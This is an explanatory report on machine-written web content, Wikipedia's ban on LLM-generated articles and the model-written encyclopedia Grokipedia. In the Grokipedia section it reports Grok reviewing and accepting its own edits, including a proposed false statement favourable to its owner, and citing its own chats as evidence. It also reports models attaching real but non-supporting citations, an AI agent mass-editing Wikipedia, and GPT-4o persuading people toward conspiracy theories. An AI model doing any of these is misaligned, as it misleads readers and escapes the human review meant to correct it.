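heise's *One-third of new websites are AI-generated* reported that the fear of more misinformation "turned out to be false". The study can't support that. heise's other suggestion, that models may look no worse because the web already had a problem with truth, is possible, but testing it would require the unreported error rate.

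### A direct comparison in newspapers

The best evidence of a difference in accuracy comes from the newspaper audit mentioned earlier, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used Pangram, which labelled 5.2 per cent of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9 per cent as a mixture of human and AI writing. They then checked 100 articles from the AI-generated group and 100 from the human group by hand, and found at least one invented or false claim in 41 per cent of the AI-generated articles and 5 per cent of the human ones. Typical errors were fabricated quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates.

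Chance can't explain a gap that large, but newspaper size could explain part of it. AI use was 9.3 per cent at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 per cent at larger ones, and small papers may also have fewer editors to catch mistakes. Comparing articles within the same paper would be fairer. Some of the researchers also work for Pangram, an AI-detection company, but it doesn't obviously benefit from AI articles being inaccurate as long as customers want to find them.

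Even a gap this wide has little effect on the average. If the rates hold for all the newspapers, and mixed articles are as accurate as human ones, the AI-generated articles raise the share of articles with a false claim from 5 to about 7 per cent. The newspaper result is therefore compatible with the null result for the web, where a change that small would have been indistinguishable from noise.

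### Whether machine text caused the changes

The correlations for tone and similarity have a different weakness. Any two things that rose fairly steadily between 2022 and 2025 will correlate across months, whether or not one caused the other. Comparing flagged and unflagged pages avoids that problem, but the two groups may contain different kinds of sites.

Machine-written sites are probably more often commercial than other sites. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study of websites whose prose is mostly machine-written, found a clear financial incentive, such as services for sale or advertising, at 79.6 per cent of these sites and 59.9 per cent of others. Commercial sites, such as a plumber's, tend to sound cheerful whoever writes them, but this can't account for the whole difference in tone. Even if every commercial site were positive and no other site were, machine-written sites would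 be only a third more positive, and flagged pages scored more than twice as high. Models therefore probably do make the web more cheerful. The mix of sites could more easily explain the smaller difference in similarity, since many business pages describe the same few services.

### What the public believes

The survey had 853 participants in three groups of about 300, and each group rated one to three of the six fears. A majority of those asked agreed with each fear. The most widely shared, at 83 per cent, was that individual writing styles are giving way to a generic voice, but the web measurements did not confirm this.

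For false claims, the reported shares who agreed, disagreed or were neutral add up to 110 per cent, so at least one of them is wrong. If the mistake is in the 75.1 per cent who agreed, the correct figure is 65.1 per cent, which is still a clear majority.

People who rarely use AI were more worried than regular users. Excluding neutral answers, 88.3 per cent of their responses agreed with the fears, against 76.2 per cent for regular users. The gap was wider between people who view AI's effect on society unfavourably (91.3 per cent) and everyone else (71.1 per cent). Attitudes to AI evidently affect what people think they see online. The wording may also have raised agreement, since every statement described a harm and survey participants tend to agree with the statements they are shown.

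Still, the survey doesn't show that the public is wrong about accuracy. Participants said whether they were "encountering factually incorrect information and hallucinations more frequently", which could cover social media and chatbots as well as websites. But the researchers tested a random selection of new websites, most of which hardly anyone visits.

### What search engines and chatbots show readers

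Readers mostly see the pages that a search engine or chatbot selects for them. *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, examined English articles and lists from the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms, collected in June 2025. A detector called Surfer classified 14 per cent of them as machine-generated, but only 7 per cent of the top-ranked results. Surfer wrongly flags about 4 per cent of human articles, so the true overall share was probably closer to 10 per cent.

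That is far below the half of new articles that Graphite found to be machine-generated, but Google may not be filtering them out. Google's search results include many articles from before ChatGPT, and older pages have had longer to attract the links that help them rank. In Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), a Google spokesperson said that not all content created with AI is spam.

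Bing seems to rank machine-written sites about as high as others. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on it between February and August 2025, and 13.6 per cent of the sites they could classify were mostly machine-written. These sites had a median rank of 12, against 11 for the others, and at least one appeared in the top ten for 44 per cent of searches. The true share is probably higher, since the open detector they used misses text from newer models. It flagged none of the 67 sites they made with a commercial website builder in September 2026.

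A familiar web address doesn't guarantee that a person wrote the site's content either. Two-thirds of the machine-written sites in Bing's results had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023. One of them, CGS.org, belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

Graphite also turned 1,000 of its search terms into questions for chatbots, and found that 18 per cent of the articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity were AI-generated. A newer audit, *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), used 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Pangram classified about 16 per cent of the sources it could check as AI-generated. The share was 27.8 per cent for Copilot, 14.7 per cent for Gemini, 9.4 per cent for Perplexity and 7.3 per cent for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure is well below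 Graphite's 18 per cent, but the questions and detectors differ, so this doesn't show an improvement. The newer figures may also be too low. When Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, it missed 31 per cent.

Chatbots draw heavily on established sources. Wikipedia was the most cited site in the audit, and government sites, where machine text is relatively rare, received a third of the citations to the 25 most cited sites. But most of the machine-generated sources came from sites that the chatbots cited only a few times, which have little reputation for a reader to judge them by. Factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool", supplied 28 of the machine-generated sources, so some readers who followed a citation would have reached another model's answer. The chatbots cited nothing in 9 per cent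 of responses and in 12 per cent of those about health.

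## English Wikipedia and its ban on generated text

Wikipedia was the source that chatbots cited most in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, and it is often the first place people look when they disagree about a fact. Because volunteers write and check it, machine text can harm it both by adding false claims and by using up their time. Chatbots may also draw away readers who would have become volunteers. On March 20, 2026, editors of the English edition banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles. The evidence on citations gives them good grounds for the ban, but it is hard to enforce against people who hide their use of language models, and it can't bring readers back.

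### How editors and readers check a claim

Wikipedia requires verifiability, not proof that a claim is true. According to its information page on large language models, all material must be traceable to a reliable published source, and quotations and anything likely to be disputed need a citation in the text. Editors may not add their own conclusions, even correct ones, if no source states them. These rules suit an encyclopedia whose authors are mostly anonymous, because a reader who can open the source doesn't need to trust the author.

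With few exceptions, edits appear before anyone reviews them. Volunteers patrol new pages, undo bad changes and tag doubtful sentences, and each article's old versions are kept in a public history.

A missing citation does limited damage under this system, because readers can see that nothing supports the sentence and an editor can tag or delete it in seconds. An invented citation hides the gap until someone searches for the book and finds that it doesn't exist. A citation to a real work that doesn't support the sentence is even harder to catch. The title appears in a library catalogue and the subject may look right, so only someone who reads the source will notice. In Hardwig's terms, the chain of appeals looks complete but ends with nobody who has evidence for the claim.

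*維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes an example from the article on *Estola albosignata*, a beetle species. A machine-written passage cited real German and French sources, but they were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism.

Spot checks offer only partial protection. If five of an article's 20 citations are mismatched, a reviewer who picks three at random and reads their sources will find nothing wrong 40 per cent of the time.

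### How much generated text arrives

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, by Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, reported the first well-known measurement. They ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on about 3,000 English articles created in August 2024, with thresholds set to flag only 1 per cent of articles from before ChatGPT. The detectors flagged about 5 per cent of the new articles as machine-generated. Allowing for false alarms, the share was roughly 4 per cent, or higher if the detectors missed some.

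Later estimates with Pangram's detector are much higher, at about 20 per cent of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15 to 16 per cent in early 2026. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Newcomers write many of the drafts, and some drafts are rejected and never seen by most readers, so a count that includes drafts is a better measure of reviewers' workload than of the encyclopedia's content. Most of the drop in early 2026 came before the March ban, so the ban probably didn't cause it. Earlier restrictions may have helped, or people may have become better at disguising generated text.

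### What happened when people opened the sources

The most useful evidence on quality comes from Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps university teachers set Wikipedia articles as coursework. It brings in about 19 per cent of new active editors on the English edition, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). Its staff ran Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text, on 3,078 articles from their programmes, and it flagged 178 of them, or 5.8 per cent. Wiki Education found that more than two-thirds of the flagged articles, at least 119, failed verification, meaning that they made claims a reader could not find in the sources cited for them.

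Human students misread sources too, so judging how much worse the machine-written articles were would require comparing the figure with one for unflagged articles. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) reports that Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, has always been able to find some failure of verifiability in his students' flagged text. This observation has the same problem, since a determined reader could probably find such a failure in many long articles by people.

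Wiki Education ran the detector on years of past student work, and it flagged nothing from before late 2022. False alarms therefore seem to be rare in student articles, though the rate may differ elsewhere.

Sage Ross, the organisation's chief technology officer, said in September 2026 that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources. He said that linking a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down". This would be expected if a model writes a sentence from what it learned in training and then looks for a source on the same subject. A model that opened the source first and wrote only what it found there should do better. One volunteer has built an AI tool that looks for mismatches between claims and citations, but 林 reports that it also makes mistakes.

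Checking at this level of detail takes a lot of time. In the autumn of 2025, 6,410 students added 5.03 million words and 49,500 references to Wikipedia, according to Wiki Education's *Reflecting on the Fall 2025 term for the Wikipedia Student Program* (2026). If opening and reading each source took only five minutes, checking them all would take one person 4,125 hours, about two years of full-time work.

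Wiki Education therefore uses the detector to decide which text to check. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* explains that staff act on a flag because flagged text is likely to fail verification. If they treat a flag only as a reason to check the sources, a false alarm takes up some of their time, but nobody has to be accused. Some flags were caused by generated text that was in the article before the student edited it.

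### From a cleanup group to a ban

In December 2023 a few volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find and repair generated text. 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* describes how they had noticed unnatural prose in articles and reproduced the style with ChatGPT. The wider community rejected a ban on generated text that year as too harsh because some editors found the tools useful.

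By 2025 reviewers were complaining about the workload. One quoted in *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts", and another wrote that cleaning up false claims and fake references took experienced editors a great deal of time. Deleting an article normally requires a seven-day discussion, so a page generated in a minute could stay up for a week while several people discussed it.

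In August 2025 editors adopted a speedy deletion rule, known as G15, which lets an administrator remove a page without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs that a model wrote it and nobody reviewed it. A typical sign is a phrase addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "your Wikipedia article". The rule covers the most careless cases, but a page whose author has deleted the chatbot's opening remark usually has to go through the ordinary process. According to the information page, the speedy criteria "seldom apply".

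A short guideline followed on November 24, 2025, telling editors not to use language models to "generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It did not cover generated additions to existing articles. In early March 2026, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others. Lebleu, a founder of the cleanup project, proposed a stronger guideline. In *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026), Lebleu said that an agent can run all day and do far more damage than a human editor, even one who uses a model. Administrators were also receiving more and more reports about generated text, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

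The guideline adopted on March 20 prohibits "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Reports give the vote as either 44 to 2 or 40 to 2, with more than 95 per cent in favour in both cases. Adair describes overwhelming support among more than 40 editors, which fits either count.

A few dozen people thus settled the rule for an encyclopedia with tens of thousands of active editors. Any editor could have joined in, but Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) found that only 3.5 per cent of active editors worked on policy and governance pages in June 2025, down from nearly 10 per cent at the peak.

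### The two exceptions

The exception for copyediting allows editors to ask a model for suggestions on their own writing and to accept some of them after review, provided that the model adds no content. The first version of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models allowed "refinements". A week later, the text quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allowed only "basic copyedits". According to the information page, this covers only corrections to spelling, punctuation and formatting, and occasionally splitting an overlong sentence. Rephrasing a paragraph counts as rewriting. The guideline advises caution because a small change in wording can leave a sentence unsupported by its source.

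The translation exception allows editors to use an LLM to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* explains that the editor must know the other language well enough to confirm the translation, remove anything the model made up, and check the original article's sources. Under Wikipedia's guidance on LLM-assisted translation, editors may keep raw output in a draft or on their own user pages while they work on it, but only if they tag it for review by someone skilled in both languages.

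Translation is the riskier of the two because it brings in whole articles at once. The Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit, pays full-time translators a monthly stipend and has models do most of the work. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* reports that editors found errors in some of the results. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye, a French noble family, cited a page of a book for the family's origins, but Lebleu checked the page and found that it did not support the claim. Even a correct translation can carry over a bad citation from the original.

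### Recognising generated text

Editors look for habits that are common in chatbot prose and rare in good encyclopedia articles. Their guide to the signs of AI writing lists heavy use of em dashes and "moreover", promotional words such as "breathtaking", and curly quotation marks where Wikipedia uses straight ones. Wiki Education's staff also noticed bold type and bulleted lists in odd places. When text looks suspicious, the cleanup project advises editors to check the citations, look at the contributor's other recent additions, and ask whether the contributor used a model.

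The stylistic signs don't prove that a text was machine-generated, because some people naturally write this way. The guideline requires more evidence than style or language to sanction an editor. It recommends considering whether the text meets the content policies and what else the editor has done recently. A high detector score is also not valid grounds for speedy deletion. This protects innocent editors, since flags are often wrong where machine text is rare.

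Citations are better evidence than writing style because anyone can repeat the check. Two editors may never agree on whether a sentence sounds like ChatGPT, but they can open the same book. If the claim is not on the cited page, editors have to remove it, no matter who wrote it.

According to Wikipedia's information page, the ban is partly redundant, since editors could already remove bad text under older policies. Its main effect is to shift work from the editors who remove generated text to the people who want to keep it. Once editors are certain or nearly certain that a model wrote a passage, they may remove it without identifying a specific error, and anyone who wants to restore it has to show that it meets the rules. Without the ban, a person could add 20 generated paragraphs in minutes and leave volunteers to refute them one by one.

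Software now helps identify generated text. A filter introduced in December 2025 logs edits that may contain it, and another, from September 2026, looks for citations that may have come from a chatbot. Since September 24, 2026, the English edition's visual editor has also warned people who paste text containing a chatbot's hidden formatting data.

### Whether the ban rewards concealment

Editors who disclose using a model give others the certainty they need to remove the text, while less honest editors can delete the telltale phrases and keep quiet. According to Wikipedia's own information page, editors should mention any model they used in the edit summary, but the origin of suspect text is very often uncertain. The page's example of a known case is a prolific author who admits, when asked, that the articles are AI-generated.

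Disclosing AI use can be unpleasant even where the ban doesn't apply. In January 2026 the Signpost, a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, republished *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), an essay by a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board. He had used Claude to help write it, and an editor added a notice above the essay suggesting that people offended by this might prefer not to read it.

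The ban probably encourages some concealment, but hiding machine text well takes effort. Someone trying to hide it has to rewrite the prose and fix the citations, because other editors check both, and doing so removes much of the harm. The people most likely to paste in an unchecked article are unlikely to do that work. The worrying case is someone with a reason to deceive, such as a company promoting itself, who polishes the style and leaves the misleading claims. Ross points out that such people used to have to work to imitate Wikipedia's neutral tone, and that models have removed that barrier.

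A ban also makes it harder to learn from model use. On most editions, researchers have to guess which edits involved a model because the page history doesn't record it. The Korean edition tags such edits, which makes clear what researchers lose without a record.

The guideline also has little effect on generated text that reaches Wikipedia through its sources. The French technology publication Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them, according to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026). Some of these references may date from before the site switched to generated text, as CGS.org, formerly a nonprofit's address, did. But an editor who writes every word by hand can still introduce a model's error by citing such a site in good faith, and the citation will match the erroneous claim.

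### Fewer human readers

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers and raises its money, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8 per cent compared with the same months of 2024. It attributed the fall to search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly, often from Wikipedia's text, and to younger people's move to social video.

In May 2025 the foundation noticed unusually heavy traffic that looked human, mostly from Brazil. It improved its method for identifying bots, applied it to data from March to August 2025, and found that much of the extra traffic in May and June came from bots designed to avoid detection. The 8 per cent fall appeared only after this correction.

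This method may exaggerate the fall if the 2024 figures still included bots that the older method had missed. For example, if bots made 3 per cent of the views counted as human in 2024, the real fall was about 5 per cent. Page views also leave out people who read Wikipedia's information in a chatbot's answer, so the number of people who benefit from the encyclopedia may have grown.

Research is mixed on whether ChatGPT has reduced Wikipedia's page views. Reeves and colleagues summarise their own earlier study, which found no effect on total page views, and one by Lyu and colleagues, which found losses on articles similar to what ChatGPT would produce. The second result makes sense if people stop visiting only for questions a chatbot can answer equally well.

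Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer editors, since people usually read Wikipedia before they edit it. Editor numbers were falling long before ChatGPT. By mid-2025, monthly edits to English articles were 55 per cent below their peak of around 2007 and the number of active editors was down 69 per cent, according to Reeves and colleagues. There were also fewer new editors, and the most active 1 per cent were doing a growing share of the work.

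The researchers looked for an effect of language models by comparing activity on discussion and governance pages with activity on articles, before and after ChatGPT's release. Relative to article edits, edits to governance pages immediately dropped by 22 per cent and edits to the discussions attached to them by 25 per cent, but the longer-term trends in editing did not change. This is only modest reassurance, because the comparison would not detect a drop that ChatGPT caused equally everywhere. The data also end in July 2025, before most of the response described above.

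AI companies now cover some of the costs. Their programs download so much that the bandwidth used for Wikimedia's images and other media has grown by 50 per cent since January 2024. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse the text for free as long as they credit it, so the Wikimedia Foundation can't charge for permission. Instead, it sells fast, reliable access to the data through Wikimedia Enterprise. Google was an early customer, and in January 2026 the foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity were also paying.

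The money can replace lost donations and pay for servers, but it doesn't directly produce volunteers. At its 2026 conference, the foundation presented a strategy to keep Wikipedia from disappearing behind chatbots, which take its content without always sending back readers, contributors or income (Claessens, 2026, *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?*). The foundation had tested machine-written summaries at the top of articles in June 2025, but stopped within the month after editors objected. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in June 2026 that newer models invent less but that the problem remains "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

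### Editions that made other choices

Each language edition sets its own rules. German editors banned generated articles in February 2026, a month before the English guideline, with almost two-thirds of voters in favour. They too allow machine translation, and they let editors use models for research and finding errors. The smaller majority suggests that German editors were more divided than the few dozen people who voted on the English rule.

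Korean Wikipedia took the opposite approach, and a volunteer there used money from the local Wikimedia association to build WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model to translate English articles and draft new ones. It handles links, templates and citations, which ordinary translation software could not handle. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reports one participant's estimate that the Korean edition has 10 per cent as many articles as the English edition but only 2.5 per cent as many active contributors, so each contributor has four times as many articles to look after.

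WikiVault's developers expected trouble and built in some safeguards. Editors have to switch the tool on in their settings, they see a notice that they must review the result, and the software tags each edit. Only 55 people, most of them experienced, used WikiVault in roughly its first ten months, yet they created 7,607 articles with it, an average of 138 each. These made up 11.1 per cent of all new articles and 27 per cent of all added text. They were longer than comparable articles and attracted more readers.

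Review then became the bottleneck, as in the backlog example at the start. Editors organised extra checking and eventually limited how much anyone could use the tool. Song and colleagues also found that translated articles carried over English editors' decisions about what to include and how to present it. Korean editors could see the problem and change the rules because the tag showed them which articles came from WikiVault. English editors have no such record, and the Korean approach may not transfer easily because it relied on a small group who mostly knew the rules well, whereas much of the generated text on the English edition comes from newcomers.

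Long before language models, simpler programs wrote large parts of some Wikipedia editions. In 2002 a bot called rambot turned American census data into short English articles about towns and counties. The Cebuano edition, in a language of the Philippines, has about six million articles, nearly all written by one Swedish programmer's bot. The edition in Volapük, a constructed language with very few speakers, has almost 59,000, many written by a bot. These programs put numbers from a database into fixed sentences, so anyone can trace a statement to its record, and they don't invent sources. An error in the database can spread to thousands of pages, but correcting those pages is also fairly mechanical. The main weakness is that there are far too few people to maintain or even read what the bots wrote.

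Machine translation has done more damage in small languages, where hardly anyone can notice mistakes. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that Kenneth Wehr, who looked after the Greenlandic edition, had found that people who did not speak the language had written almost every article, often with machine translation. He asked for the edition to be closed, and Wikimedia's language committee agreed. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations.

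Such errors can also compound. For some small languages, Wikipedia is one of the largest collections of text online, so developers use it to train translation systems. If the articles contain bad machine translation, the next system learns from it, and people use that system to produce more articles. Greenlandic speakers who doubt an article may find little else in their language to check it against, while English speakers have thousands of other sources.

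## Grokipedia and reference works written by a model

On October 27, 2025, almost five months before English Wikipedia's editors banned generated text, Elon Musk's AI company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written and edited by its language model, Grok. It opened with about 885,000 articles. Musk, who regards Wikipedia as politically biased, promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". Where Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia, it tends to cite weaker sources, and its articles on politicians lean further right on average. A model could still make a good common reference in principle, and experiments with chatbots offer some support for this. They also show that the results depend heavily on the model's instructions, which its owner controls.

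### How Grok writes and corrects articles

Musk described the method on a podcast shortly after the launch. Grok was to take Wikipedia's million most popular articles, research whatever else was publicly available, fix mistakes and "add a lot more context", according to PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. Articles often carry the line "Fact-checked by Grok", the same model that wrote the text.

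Readers cannot edit articles, but they can submit corrections through a form, and Grok approves or rejects them. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports a finding by Columbia University's Tow Center that Grok itself was making more than three-quarters of the suggestions. It accepted two-thirds of its own and 70 per cent of those from people. On January 31, 2026, a day after the release of files about Jeffrey Epstein that mentioned Musk several times, Grok suggested adding a statement to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him.

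DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that a mass rewrite on March 14 apparently caused the public log to relabel many accepted corrections as rejected, even where the article still contained them. After late April, Grok stopped deciding on suggestions at all. The researchers tested this by suggesting an easy edit, that SpaceX had gone public in June, and it stayed in the queue with identical requests from other users. They then examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages and found no decision from the previous three months. About 480 pages had archived copies from before and after the freeze, and their text had not changed.

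Grok began rechecking entries and handling suggestions again in September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). Wikipedia also has long backlogs, but any of its thousands of volunteers could have added SpaceX's listing without waiting for one company to restart a program.

### Who uses it

According to its home page, Grokipedia had more than 6 million articles by August 2026, close to English Wikipedia's 7 million. Its readership is far smaller than Wikipedia's. DiResta and Robertson cite an estimate of 6.7 million visits in June 2026, which made it the 11,022nd most visited website. Grokipedia's own counters show much higher numbers, including 83 million views for the article on Barack Obama. At June's rate, the whole site would take about a year to receive that many visits, so the counters probably include automated traffic.

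More people may see Grokipedia's text through chatbots. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, a comparison by the search-marketing data company Ahrefs, counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 70 times as many, at 24.9 million. The Grokipedia count dates from March 2026 and may now be too high. Stan Ventures, a search-marketing vendor, reports that Google was demoting Grokipedia in its search results around then and that citations in AI answers also fell.

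### What Grokipedia took from Wikipedia

For *What did Elon change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 99.8 per cent of Grokipedia in the days after its launch and compared it with Wikipedia. They found that 56 per cent of the Grokipedia articles carried a notice saying the content was adapted from Wikipedia. (Triedman also works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise but did this study independently.)

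The researchers split each article into overlapping passages of 250 tokens and scored how similar the passages were in meaning to those in the Wikipedia version. Articles with the notice had an average similarity of 0.90, and those without it 0.77. The scores don't measure how much text was copied, because two people writing independently about the same town would also produce similar passages. But some articles without the notice do contain copied text. The entry on an Indian power station repeats Wikipedia's opening sentences, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

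Grok rewrote articles on popular and disputed subjects more heavily. In *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared 17,790 of Wikipedia's most edited articles with their Grokipedia counterparts and classed only 34 per cent of the pairs as highly similar. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 93 per cent of the 2,056 Grokipedia articles on subjects Wikipedia lists as controversial had no notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia. Grok was also more likely to rewrite Wikipedia's best articles, which presumably needed it least, than its short, unfinished ones.

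### Sources and errors

Triedman and Mantzarlis rated the sources using a list on which Wikipedia's editors record their judgments of frequently discussed publications. Because this method favours Wikipedia, whose editors try to follow the list, they also used scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources Wikipedia's editors call generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
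| Citations to sources Wikipedia's editors call generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to sites that outside raters score at 0.6 or more out of 1 | 27.4% | 21.3% |
| Articles with at least one source on Wikipedia's blacklist | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The two ratings agree, though they leave out most of the sources that either encyclopedia cites. The worst sources are rare in Grokipedia, which cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times among tens of millions of citations. Grokipedia also relied more than Wikipedia on academic and government sources, so the difference between them is not simply one of good and bad sourcing.

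Grokipedia cited nearly twice as many sources as Wikipedia overall, but it probably had fewer references in the most edited articles. In those articles, Mohammadi and Yasseri counted 20 references per 1,000 words on Grokipedia and 35 on Wikipedia, and Grokipedia's versions were only about a fifth longer. A reader who doubts a sentence in one of these articles is less likely to find a source for it on Grokipedia.

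Some of Grokipedia's sources are conversations with Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to chats that users had shared on X, Musk's social network. One chat, cited for a sentence about the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt, begins with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok's answer ends with a note that some of the dirt is speculative. Grokipedia presents the same material with a numbered footnote, and readers have to open the link to learn that the evidence is an earlier answer from the same model. English Wikipedia's editors have ruled out Grokipedia as a source partly because of this kind of circularity.

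PolitiFact examined text that Grok had added to text from Wikipedia and found claims with no reference, claims their references did not support, and misleading or opinionated wording. Grokipedia's article on the singer Feist copied Wikipedia's but added that her father had died in May 2021, citing an article from 2017. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) found two entries about himself, one of which mixed his career with that of a baseball coach of the same name. He also thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grok's ability to find details in obscure parts of the web.

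These examples show that Grokipedia contains serious errors, but not how common they are. A reader choosing between the two encyclopedias would most want to know how often each is wrong, but none of the large comparisons checked a random sample of claims from both.

### Political slant

The simplest test of slant is to check which news outlets an article cites. Among the articles Grok had changed most, Mohammadi and Yasseri found that Grokipedia's versions cited more right-leaning outlets on average than Wikipedia's, especially on religion and history. But many articles moved left, and even the rewritten ones cited mostly left-leaning outlets.

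*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four language models, Claude, DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok, to rate articles on 1,394 members of government from around the world. The five-point scale ran from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. On average, the models found bias in 39 per cent of Grokipedia's articles and 30 per cent of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and harsher on those from parties that support gay rights, whom Wikipedia's articles somewhat favoured.

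Grok also rated Grokipedia as slightly less neutral than Wikipedia, finding 66 per cent of Grokipedia's articles neutral against 70 per cent of Wikipedia's. The definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia's policy, which might have biased the result, but removing the definition in a test on 100 pairs left 86 per cent of ratings unchanged. A bigger weakness is that the researchers have not checked whether human readers would agree with the models.

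Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a classifier that estimates whether the author of a sentence supports conservatives or liberals. An article's lean is the average probability for conservatives minus the average for liberals. They compared this with a score based on politicians' votes in Congress, which is negative for liberals and positive for conservatives. Among the 1,022 politicians with a score, lean rose twice as steeply with conservatism on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The difference between the two encyclopedias follows roughly this line:

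shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

The biography of a conservative with a score of 0.5 moves right by 0.18, and that of a strong liberal with a score of −0.6 moves left by 0.07. At a score of −0.3, there is no shift. This explains why Democrats' biographies did not move on average, while 89 per cent of Republicans' moved right.

Koch and Posztos's equation suggests that Grokipedia both stretches the political spectrum and favours a party, although they conclude that it only stretches the spectrum. Stretching alone would not move a politician in the exact centre, but in their equation such a politician moves right by 0.067. The average shift across 98,013 biographies of all kinds was only 0.002, so the classifier does not simply score all of Grok's prose as conservative.

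The shift's meaning for readers is less clear because the classifier can't distinguish an author who takes a side from one who describes a politician's position. Wikipedia reports that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed an abortion ban, and Grokipedia introduces the same fact with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier rates Grokipedia's version as almost certainly written by someone who supports conservatives, although the phrase could be a fair description of DeWine. Koch and Posztos also found no extra help for 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent money, but the group was so small that they could rule out only a large effect.

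### Chatbots as a common reference

Grokipedia is a single product, and its faults may come from xAI's choices rather than from any limit of language models. Models could still serve as a shared reference, because people who would never read the same newspaper put their questions to the same few chatbots. If those chatbots give similar answers and base them on good evidence, people on opposite sides could come to agree on more facts. On X, a user can ask Grok about a post and everyone in the thread can see the reply, which partly solves the problem that chatbot answers are private.

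The best-known evidence comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), in which 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model as true and one as misleading. The effect was large for this kind of research, but most people still believed the theory afterwards. Someone who began at 80 on the 100-point belief scale would typically have ended at 64.

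Later experiments supported the result. Boissin and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with 955 people and told some of them they were talking to a human expert. The conversations worked about equally well either way, so the arguments seem to matter more than any special trust in machines.

Language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against theories that 2,724 Americans were unsure about. A version without safeguards raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the ordinary version did almost as well. A later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief. Instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies, so true claims have some advantage, but only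 when the model is told to stick to them.

Models have a mixed record as fact-checkers. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed political headlines to 2,159 Americans, some of whom also saw ChatGPT's verdicts. ChatGPT correctly identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not make people better overall at telling true from false. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes than the early model used in the study.

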